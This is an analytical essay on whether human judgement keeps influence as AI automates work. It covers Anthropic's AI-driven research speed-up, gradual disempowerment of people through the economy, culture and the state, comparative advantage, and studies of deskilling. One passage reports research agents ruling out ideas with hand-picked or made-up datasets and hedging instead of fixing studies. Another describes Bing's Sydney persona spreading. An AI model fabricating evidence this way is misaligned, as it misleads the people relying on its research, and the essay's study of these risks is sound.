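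The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company sees as an example of Amdahl's law. If writing a program takes eight hours and checking it takes two, a tool that writes instantly makes the whole job only five times faster, because the two hours of checking remain. A long queue for human review shows that the company still relies on it, but whether the reviewers improve the code depends on how many errors they catch and how much good code they spoil.

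METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, checked some of Anthropic's claims by examining internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Human researchers remain in control and use AI mostly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

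Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI but considers this estimate very uncertain. Readers must take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions as a way to avoid showing others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which he also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

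The most important comparison for Ghost-H is between people working with AI and AI working alone, because it shows what the people contribute. None of these productivity figures measures that. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and partly because one person's gain need not speed up the whole company. Even a perfect version of the figure would only compare people who have AI with people who don't, so it couldn't show whether a researcher who is 12 times as productive is indispensable or is holding back a system that would do better without her.

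Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to the right comparison by having AI agents do research without people. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model the central research questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional credits for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. The agents had completed all the engineering without human help, but the graders gave their papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

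Most of the failures came from poor judgement. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, then ruled them out using small datasets they had hand-picked or made up. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and finished with over half of the model budget unspent. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the authors would later make and, in dozens of rounds, never recommended acceptance. The agents needed a better study, but they responded by adding caveats to the findings they had. A human collaborator could have contributed a great deal without noticing anything the AI reviewers had missed.

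Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the text and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also repeated the experiment on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways. Blind review would have removed the graders' bias, but it is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

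The experiment is compatible with Anthropic's 26%, because an agent that completes most of a defined task under supervision can still fail when it has to decide what the task should be. Choosing the task is probably where human judgement adds most to AI research at present, but the evidence is about the agents of mid-2026. The share of Anthropic's work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so this weakness may not be permanent.

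### What might remain if AI were better at every task?

People could keep some intellectual work even if AI were better at all of it, as long as AI's time was scarce. Economists call this comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is better spent on law. The argument weakens if another hour of AI time costs less than an hour of a person's, or if the person's mistakes cost more than the AI time she saves. A more lasting human contribution would have to be something that more capable AI would not replace.

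Choosing goals is the most obvious task where human judgement might keep improving on what AI produces. A perfect forecast of who will repay a loan doesn't settle whether a bank should maximise its profit or help to revive a poor district. So it seems that people could let AI work out how to reach every goal and still choose the goals themselves.

But most goals are means to other goals. When OpenAI's staff set research priorities, they are partly judging which projects will produce better models, and an AI system might come to judge that better than they do. Only the choice of final aims would be safe from this kind of competition, and that choice might take very little thought. A society could tell its AI systems once to keep everyone healthy and cheerful, then contribute no further thought for centuries.

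A deeper problem is that people may not be able to describe their goals in terms that cover what a far more intelligent system could do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer approaches this through an analogy. He imagines that ants had somehow been able to make humans serve the ants' interests, and describes the results in a series of invented memoirs by the humans.

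In one memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, which are tasks the ants understand. They never study disease, so they are helpless when the colonies start dying. In another memoir, the humans understand the fungus that is killing the ants but may only take actions that ants could recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from the colony, but they can't develop an antifungal drug. If the ants allow more freedom, they lose track of what they have allowed. Humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters set up vast anteater farms so they can kill more. The ants couldn't grasp what an anteater farm is even if someone tried to explain it.

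The last memoir, which is the most relevant to human goals, describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences that tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The Council decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about this, and they stopped asking the ants long ago. Conitzer doubts that there is a meaningful answer to what the ants would want, because an ant that could understand the options would no longer be much like an ant.

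Conitzer writes about how to align AI with human interests, but his argument also bears on whether goals could be a lasting human contribution. If people give narrow instructions, their thinking affects the result, but AI can't give much of the help it otherwise could. Broad instructions allow more help but leave AI to make the important choices when it interprets them. In the last memoir, the ants' wishes still matter to the Council, but the Council does all the thinking about them.

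The analogy depends on AI surpassing people as completely as people surpass ants, and Conitzer discusses reasons to doubt that it will. AI might know every subject only about as well as a gifted person could know one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, given enough effort and help. Language and culture might also let human understanding keep growing. He finds that idea fairly plausible, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond human comprehension. He suggests quantum physics may already be close to the limit, because a century of work has produced little intuitive grasp of it. Unlike ants, people can also know that they are missing something and ask about it, which at least gives them a chance to notice when an explanation makes no sense.

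The value of human goals also depends on whether there are facts about right and wrong that hold whatever anyone thinks. If there are, a superintelligent AI might be better than people at discovering them, and could then improve on human views about what to aim for. Conitzer thinks people who believe in such facts can feel more comfortable leaving decisions to AI. If there are no such facts, AI can't find the right goals by reasoning better, and what people care about becomes harder to replace.

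Preferences might therefore remain useful for longer than judgements about goals. A man who says he would rather live by the sea than in the mountains is not competing with AI, and a system that wants to serve him has to take his answer into account. But having a preference need not involve much thinking. The ants in the last memoir reveal preferences through their behaviour without contributing any judgement. An AI system could also learn to predict the man's answer, perhaps more reliably than he could.

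The strongest reply is that some preferences don't exist until a person has thought about them. The man may spend a year deciding whether to live by the sea or near his sister, and change his mind twice. If his new home depends on that deliberation, his thinking has affected the result, even if AI found the house and handled the purchase. A prediction made at the start of the year would at best forecast his reasoning. If the system acted on the prediction and he never did the reasoning, his only contribution would be what the system had already learned about him. People could therefore keep contributing in this way only if their institutions waited for them to make up their minds.

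The last candidate is first-hand knowledge, which mattered in the case of the radiologist who heard about the old injury. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and that no central planner could collect it all. A farmer may know that one corner of a field floods after a dry spring, and a neighbour may know why a family has stopped sending its children to school. However intelligent a system is, it can't deduce such facts from records that don't contain them.

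Hayek's planner, however, didn't have cheap sensors or a way to talk to every citizen by phone. As more of life is recorded, fewer facts are known to only one person. Once the farmer has told the system about the flooding, it can use that fact without him. He would still contribute thought if he noticed things nobody had asked about and realised they mattered, but if he only answered questions, he would be more like a rain gauge, supplying data for the system to interpret.

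First-hand knowledge of what being human is like might never enter the records. Conitzer considers an AI that surpasses people intellectually in every way but has no access to this knowledge. He compares it to the philosopher Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist, who knows everything about the physics of colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has never seen red. An AI like this might need people to keep telling it what grief, boredom or a long retirement is like, however good its neuroscience became.

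This role would be more secure than the farmer's, since no sensor could take it over. But it rests on an unproven assumption about machine minds, and a system without such experience might still predict what people will say about their grief. Conitzer also allows that people might supply enough of this insight in advance. One generation could then describe its inner life thoroughly, and later generations could add something only where their own experience differed from that description.

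## Why would societies hand over decisions they could keep?

A bank may dismiss a loan officer for being expensive or slow, even though she still catches more mistakes than she makes. If enough institutions did the same, human judgement could lose its influence while it was still useful. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains in detail why institutions might do this and why the people affected could struggle to stop them.

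### Why institutions serve people in the first place

Kulveit and colleagues offer two reasons why economies, cultures and governments give people much of what they want. People control these institutions deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people's work and thought. A government can't collect taxes without clerks, and it has to listen to protesters if its soldiers won't fire on them. This need may do more than deliberate control to keep institutions useful to people, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

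AI could remove institutions' need for people. An institution that can run on machines loses less by ignoring people. People's deliberate control over it also weakens, because much of that control depended on their being needed. A strike at a warehouse, for example, achieves little if robots can run the warehouse. Without turning against anyone, the institution can go on pursuing profit, attention or security, but it has fewer reasons to do so in ways that suit people. If it already profits from something harmful, such as an addictive product, AI may help it do more of that.

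People can buy things mainly because somebody pays them to work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer fund most purchases, and producers would serve whoever had the money instead. Wages kept funding purchases after earlier machines arrived because those machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person has to know which sum to do, whereas AI may come to do both.

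Kulveit and colleagues draw on evolutionary theory to describe culture. Ideas, habits and stories compete to spread, and until now they have needed human hosts. This limited the harm they could do, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can create and repeat ideas themselves. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, defensive persona called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers covered them, and the persona entered the training data of later models. Even other companies' models would adopt it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and much of its spread was due to people, but it lasted partly because models could easily reproduce it.

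States have depended on people for taxes, administration and military service, which gave rulers a reason to educate their subjects and sometimes to share power with them. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. AI could generate revenue, handle administration and operate weapons instead. Officials and soldiers can refuse an order they think is wrong, so replacing them with AI could also remove an informal check on power.

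Kulveit and colleagues apply their distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment to all three systems.

| System | What ties it to people now | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Wages and consumer spending | People are well off but make few economic decisions | People struggle to afford necessities |
| Culture | Human hosts for every idea | Human art flourishes at the margins of a culture that AI mostly produces | AI makes culture for other AI, or to manipulate people |
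| State | Taxes, officials, soldiers and willing compliance | Elections continue, but AI drafts and applies much of the law | The state treats people as a risk to manage, under laws they can't understand |

They compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence within modern states. The comparison helps readers picture the outcome but doesn't explain how it would come about, because those peoples lost their influence largely through conquest.

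### How a loss in one system spreads to the others

If people use one of the three systems to correct another, they may lose influence over the one they use. If AI took most jobs, for example, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could then buy things again, but they would depend on the state for their living at a time when it no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The same could happen if voters asked the state to protect them from manipulative AI media, since this would give it more power over what they read and hear.

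Companies could also use their new wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A government under their influence might then allow them to automate more jobs, which would make them richer still. AI could speed this up by finding opportunities for influence that human lobbyists would miss.

But a link between two systems can spread a recovery as well as a loss. A government that still answered to its voters could break up an AI monopoly, which would leave the companies with less money for lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the links alone make neither outcome more likely, so their prediction of decline also depends on the claim that companies, states and individuals all have incentives to replace people with AI.

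### Two firms, one of which keeps human sign-off

Suppose two haulage firms receive the same 1,000 requests for quotes each day and use the same AI to answer them. A job earns $100 before the cost of mistakes. The AI replies within seconds, but in 2% of jobs it misses something, such as a low bridge on the route, and the firm pays $500 to fix the mistake. Managers could catch all these mistakes by spending five minutes on each quote, at a cost of $3 in wages, but quotes would queue for review and customers would wait an hour for a reply. If one firm replies sooner, 40% of customers accept its quote at once. The rest compare both quotes and split evenly between the firms.

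| What the firms do | Daily profit |
|---|---|
| Both keep human sign-off | $47,000 each |
| Both drop it | $45,000 each |
| Only one keeps it | $27,000 for the firm that keeps it, $63,000 for its rival |

Each firm earns more by dropping sign-off, whatever the other does. But if both drop it, each earns $2,000 a day less than if both had kept it. The managers do add value, since they correct every mistake and spoil no good quotes. But a firm that keeps them while its rival doesn't loses $20,000 in business because of the delay, on top of the $3,000 a day it pays in wages.

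The result depends on how many customers take the first quote and how much each mistake costs the firm. If fewer than about 4% of customers took the first quote, both firms could afford to keep their managers. The firms would also keep their managers if each mistake cost them more than $2,300. A court could raise the cost that high by making firms pay for all the damage they cause. Competition therefore pushes people out fastest where customers want quick answers and someone else pays for mistakes.

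Kulveit and colleagues describe further pressures. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power to run it, whereas a new manager needs years of training. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow labour laws that don't apply to software. People may even stop preparing for a career before AI can do the work, because they expect that it soon will. A firm that later wanted human managers again might find that nobody had learned the job.

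Decisions may pass from people to machines in stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI working alone. If these teams are more efficient, they could win even if their work reflects human values less well, and important work would then drift away from what people care about. A haulage firm might advertise that a manager approves every quote, but give her four seconds to approve each one.

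Governments face similar pressures from rival states. A country that insists on human officers and officials may fear losing a war or an economic race to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues cite work on competition between states in which MacInnes and others conclude that "what is effective becomes mandatory" even when it is bad for people.

An organisation that depends on AI can find it hard to go back. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it may keep the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off but have no workable alternative. A haulage firm that had dismissed its managers could still unplug the AI, but would then have nobody to answer 1,000 requests a day. The firm could avoid this by keeping some experienced staff and practising without the AI, but competition also discourages spending money on that.

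### Could people keep working while their share of income fell to zero?

The economist Pascual Restrepo has built a model of how far an economy's need for people could fall. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of useful work, given enough computing power, or "compute". He also assumes that the supply of compute will grow without limit. The amount X of any one kind of work is

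X = L + Q/α

where L is the amount that people do, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If α is 100, then 500 units of compute add as much as five people. AI may need a great deal of compute for some jobs, so it won't necessarily be worth automating everything that AI can do.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, unless its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, advancing science, keeping order and making decisions. "Supplementary" work can stay fixed without limiting growth, and might include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges. He offers these lists as illustrations, since the boundary will depend on what people want and how the economy develops.

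In the model, AI eventually helps with all the bottleneck work. If only people did it, the amount would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and each extra unit would become more valuable until it was worth using compute to produce. People may still do some of this work alongside AI. They may also do some supplementary work without AI, because the compute is more valuable elsewhere.

If all work is bottleneck work, the long-run result is a simple sum:

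output = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is all the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace everyone who works, and A is the output from each unit of compute. People earn A × H in total, so labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). If H and Q are both 10, people earn half of all income. If Q then grows to 990, their share falls to 1%, although their work and pay haven't changed. If half of them then stopped working, output would fall by only 0.5%. Supplementary work makes the formula more complicated, but labour's share still tends to zero, because nobody can earn more than it would cost to replace them with compute.

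Computers could eventually have far more processing power than all human brains combined, according to figures Restrepo cites. He gives estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and that all the world's computers could eventually perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Ten billion brains would perform at most 10<sup>28</sup>. But he puts the current capacity of computers at about 10<sup>21</sup>, far below the 10<sup>25</sup> that ten billion brains would perform at the lower estimate. These figures are rough, and he gives no date for when computers would overtake people.

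The same model suggests that total wages would be higher than before AGI, because otherwise people could set up a zone without AGI and earn as much there as they used to. Restrepo admits that this argument fails if production also needs something else scarce, such as land, because the zone would then have to compete for it with the AI economy.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, raise broader doubts about workers' prospects. The model assumes that compute will grow, and rare minerals could limit economic growth however much compute there is. They also question the model's assumption that people earn what their work adds to output. If the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics, they might be able to pay workers less than that.

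Restrepo suggests that governments could hand out the income from AI, or treat compute as a public resource and share its returns. This would protect people's living standards but might not preserve their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to stay in power during rapid technological change. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

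Labour's share of income also differs from human influence on decisions. A court might keep its human judges because automating them wasn't worth the compute, and their thinking would still decide cases. Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, thinks most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. In his paper, he says only that much of today's work may stay human. Since he counts decision-making as a bottleneck, people in his model could keep much of their work but have little effect on the decisions that drive growth. He concludes that people would no longer feel that they would be missed.

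### Would comparative advantage keep people involved?

Comparative advantage makes it worthwhile for a lawyer who types fast to employ a slower secretary, and it might also give AI systems a reason to trade with people. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin relate this to the idea that AGI might find people useful the way people might find ants useful, if the two could trade. They suggest that Restrepo's model could be seen as a formal version of this idea.

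The theory gives a good reason to expect some human work to survive, but it doesn't imply that AI would leave any important field entirely to people. Restrepo points out that in the economist David Ricardo's two-country illustration of the theory, only one country had to specialise. A huge country trading with a tiny one may need more of both goods than its partner can supply, so it makes both and sets their prices. In the AI economy, people are like the tiny country. They can sell everything they make, but if they stopped, AI would make slightly more of it and hardly anyone would notice.

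Comparative advantage also concerns what gets produced, not who makes decisions. Someone might earn a good living carving chairs for people who own data centres, but the trade wouldn't give her any say in what the data centres did. She would have more say if the owners badly needed something they could get only from her, but AI would give them another source.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their revenue from something other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them "rentier states", and the usual examples depend on oil. Kulveit and colleagues use them to suggest what might happen to a state that got its revenue from AI. A government that doesn't tax its people gives them less reason to take part in politics, and it can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army.

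Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, make the same comparison. They also quote a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

In this formula, α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, roughly as in the United States, taxes on labour can raise at most about 46% of GDP. If capital's share rises to 90%, that maximum falls below 10%. The government would then need another source of revenue, most obviously AI.

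The comparison is useful because it rests on real states, but they vary a great deal. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it remains one and still taxes its citizens heavily. This suggests that new wealth is less dangerous to a state whose institutions are already strong. Irwin and colleagues claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is doubtful at least for Saudi Arabia and Oman. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still spend generously on them, for example to avoid unrest. The comfortable form of Ghost-H might resemble a generous oil state more than a poor one.

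The comparison with oil states may be too mild, because an oil state still needs people to serve as police, soldiers and officials, and a ruler who loses their support can fall within days. AI could do those jobs too. The comparison may also be misleading, because AI profits, unlike oil fields, can move to another country. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational companies shift digital assets to countries with low taxes. A state could therefore lose its tax income from workers without gaining any from AI, and have too little money to buy loyalty.

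### Could AI represent the people it replaces?

If everybody had an AI system that faithfully pursued their interests, it could read every bill before parliament, negotiate with employers and warn its user about policies that would leave her worse off. Kulveit and colleagues suggest "AI delegates" of this kind, which could keep up with an AI economy when people couldn't.

AI that faithfully follows its users' goals could still leave them worse off. The quoting systems in the haulage example did exactly what their owners wanted, but the owners still ended up with less money than if they had both kept their managers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a whole society could gradually end up worse off in the same way, even if every AI system pursued the goals its user had set.

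The owners lost money because neither could rely on the other to keep human sign-off. If delegates could negotiate with little effort and commit their users to a deal, they might prevent many such losses. They might also organise a boycott among a million people who would be too busy to organise it themselves. This is a good reason to think the drift is avoidable, provided users still have something to bargain with. A worker whose labour nobody needs, and who owns nothing, can threaten to withhold only her vote, her custom or her cooperation. Her delegate can't make a government care about these, even though it can use them more skilfully than she could.

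Even a successful system of delegates could lead to Ghost-H. A woman who has no time to study a pension reform might ask her delegate to work out what she would want, much as the Council did for Conitzer's ants. If the delegate judged well, the reform would serve her interests, and Kulveit and colleagues would have less to worry about. But she would have contributed no thinking to it. For her to contribute, the delegate would have to wait while she made up her mind, which would make it slower than delegates that didn't wait.

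### Does slow adoption make the danger remote?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology". According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, advances in AI's abilities affect society through a long chain of causes. The benefits and risks appear when organisations use AI, not when developers build it. This gives companies, governments and individuals many chances to shape those effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

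In slides on the same theme, Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories, which required changes to organisations and business models as well as new equipment. He reports that about 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He puts the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These estimates predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are not a guide to current use. They also don't show how many decisions people had handed over, because they count hours, and an official might spend one minute a day with an AI system and let it decide whom to investigate.

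Cost can also slow adoption. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already perform. It estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades, even if automation costs halved every year. A bakery, for instance, is unlikely to install a camera system to inspect loaves that the baker can check at no extra cost. Cost is a weaker obstacle in office work, where a firm may need little new equipment to use a general-purpose model.

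But adoption can also be fast, as Anthropic's figures for its own research suggest. Other firms may take much longer, because an AI developer has expert staff and strong reasons to use its own product. Using AI in the developer's research could still affect those firms by producing better models, which would make AI more attractive to adopt.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, agrees that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. A similar reply is open to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument never depended on speed. A society that replaced 1% of its human decision-makers each year would still replace most of them within a century. Slow adoption helps only if people use the extra time to notice what is happening and decide which decisions to keep.

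An end to progress in AI would be a more serious problem for their argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that these all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Thompson and colleagues give reasons why progress might slow. The performance of microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms have made up for some of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But most of the improvement came from spending more on compute, which can't go on indefinitely unless the spending pays off. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, people would probably keep making many of their own decisions, though perhaps not those that current systems can make cheaply.

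### What if the AI is worse than the people it replaces?

Competition can favour an AI system that makes worse decisions than people do, as long as it is cheap enough. A society that handed many of its decisions to such systems would be a "Slopworld", after the slang for shoddy AI output. People would give the machines authority because they seemed competent and saved money, not because they had outwitted anyone.

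Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year. Its human assessors cost $60 per claim and get 5% wrong, while an AI system costs $2 per claim and gets 9% wrong. By switching to AI, the insurer saves $5.8 million but makes 4,000 more mistakes. If each mistake costs a customer $2,500, customers lose $10 million. Society is worse off, but the insurer gains from the switch unless it bears at least 58% of that $10 million.

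Customers might not leave, because most people make few claims and can't easily tell whether a refusal was fair. The AI's letters may also be more polite and better written than the assessors'. If other insurers also switch to AI, customers have nowhere better to go. As the old assessors retire, the company loses the people who could have measured how often the AI was wrong. It may even train its next system on the decisions of the last one.

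This would count as Ghost-H if it happened across society, even though people would still be better than AI at much of the work. They would be like the engineer whose report on the cracked dam nobody reads. The society would be fragile, because nobody competent would be watching when something important failed.

Several things make a complete Slopworld unlikely. Bad decisions about aircraft or electricity soon become obvious, and lawsuits can make a company pay for its mistakes. A rival insurer could hire human assessors and advertise the difference. AI is also improving quickly, so a system that is worse than people this year may not be next year. The danger is greater in work such as counselling, teaching or social services, where quality is hard to see and the people who suffer from bad decisions aren't the ones who chose the system. Such a mistake would still be worth correcting. If somebody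 still knew how to assess a claim, bringing back the insurer's human assessors would cost $5.8 million a year and save customers $10 million.

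## Does relying on AI weaken people's own ability to think?

The insurer can bring back its human assessors only if they can still assess a claim. Psychologists call it "cognitive offloading" when someone uses an outside aid for mental work they would otherwise do themselves. People do this whenever they write a shopping list, usually without harm. The worry about AI is "deskilling", which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task.

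Relying on AI could affect the insurer's staff in three ways. A trainee who joins after the AI arrives may never learn the job. An assessor with twenty years' experience may get worse through lack of practice. Her colleague may keep his skills but accept whatever the AI recommends. If the system failed one morning, all three might do badly, and nobody could tell from that day's work which problem each of them had. The colleague could recover as soon as he started reading the files again. The experienced assessor might need a few weeks of practice, and the trainee would need somebody to teach her the job.

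In most experiments, people use AI for a while and are then tested without it. To explain a low score, a researcher would also need to know how good the person was beforehand, how hard they tried on the test, and how fast they improve once they practise alone. The main studies measure at most two of these.

### Never learning the skill

Ke and others (2026), writing about medical education, call this "never-skilling". The best-known evidence for it comes from schools. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but not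 answers, and some without AI.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test that followed. Students with a version of ChatGPT that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as students without AI. For example, if the students without AI had solved 40 out of 100 practice problems and scored 60 on the test, the ordinary ChatGPT group would have solved 59 and scored 50, and the hint group would have solved 91 and scored about 60.

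The students with ChatGPT learned less than their classmates from the same lessons, though they may still have known more mathematics at the end than at the start. The hint group did far better in practice than anyone else but learned no more. Doing well with AI was therefore a poor sign of learning. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, even if they were high achievers. A student who wrongly thinks he understands fractions has no reason to go back to them. But the study covered only one school and a handful of topics, and it used a chatbot from 2023.

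Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect in adult programmers. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. All of them knew Python, but none had used Trio. Half could use an assistant running on GPT-4o, which would write the whole solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

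The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives 17%. They weren't significantly faster on average, but all of them finished, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding and explaining faults in code. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, while the typical AI user ran into one. People who review AI's code need to be able to debug, and those who never learn will catch only a small share of its errors, however carefully they read.

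Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six groups by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix the errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
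| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who scored 86% and those who scored 39% all got their code from the AI, but the higher scorers then asked questions about it. Typing in the AI's code by hand took longer than pasting it and made no notable difference to quiz scores. So thinking about the code probably helped, rather than spending more time on it. But only two people were in the higher-scoring group, and everyone chose their own way of working, so the curious or able programmers may have been the ones who asked better questions.

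In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions some readers' conclusion that the study proves AI makes people slower and dumber. His doubt seems fair. The programmers had known nothing about Trio an hour earlier, so they had no skill in it to lose. They were paid a flat $150 and told to finish as fast as they could, and they may never have needed Trio again, in which case leaving it to the AI was sensible. More than half had also been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, which supported the research, describes them as mostly junior engineers. Shen and Tamkin, however, expect a larger effect from coding agents, which require even less of the user than a chatbot does, and many programmers have since moved to agents.

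*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, comes closer to separating the use of AI from the loss of practice. It varied how much it cost participants to ask AI for help. They asked more when help cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Their progress depended more on how much reasoning they still did alone than on how many requests they made. Here too, people who found the puzzles hard probably asked for more help, which would make help look more harmful than it was.

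FutureEd, an education think tank, describes the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* as further evidence that students use AI to skip the effort that leads to learning. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

Other studies found that AI helped people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those who received help written by ChatGPT showed learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Help written by human tutors did no better than ChatGPT's. Some of the contrast with the Turkish trial comes from the comparison group, since people who are stuck and get no help may learn very little. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI helped disadvantaged students control their own learning when its rules barred it from giving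 answers.

These results are more consistent than the papers' titles suggest. People learned when AI explained things or gave hints, and learned less when it did the exercise for them. AI can also help people do a task without teaching them or weakening their skills. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and others in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but could no longer do it without the AI. Wiles and others compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Someone who takes off an exoskeleton loses the extra strength but is no weaker than before she put it on.

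### Losing a skill one already has

Evidence that people have lost a skill has to come from people who were good at it before AI arrived. The main example is colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge these doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

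Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. They compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those in the three months after it, 1,443 patients in all. The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, describes the doctors as experienced, so poor training is an unlikely explanation.

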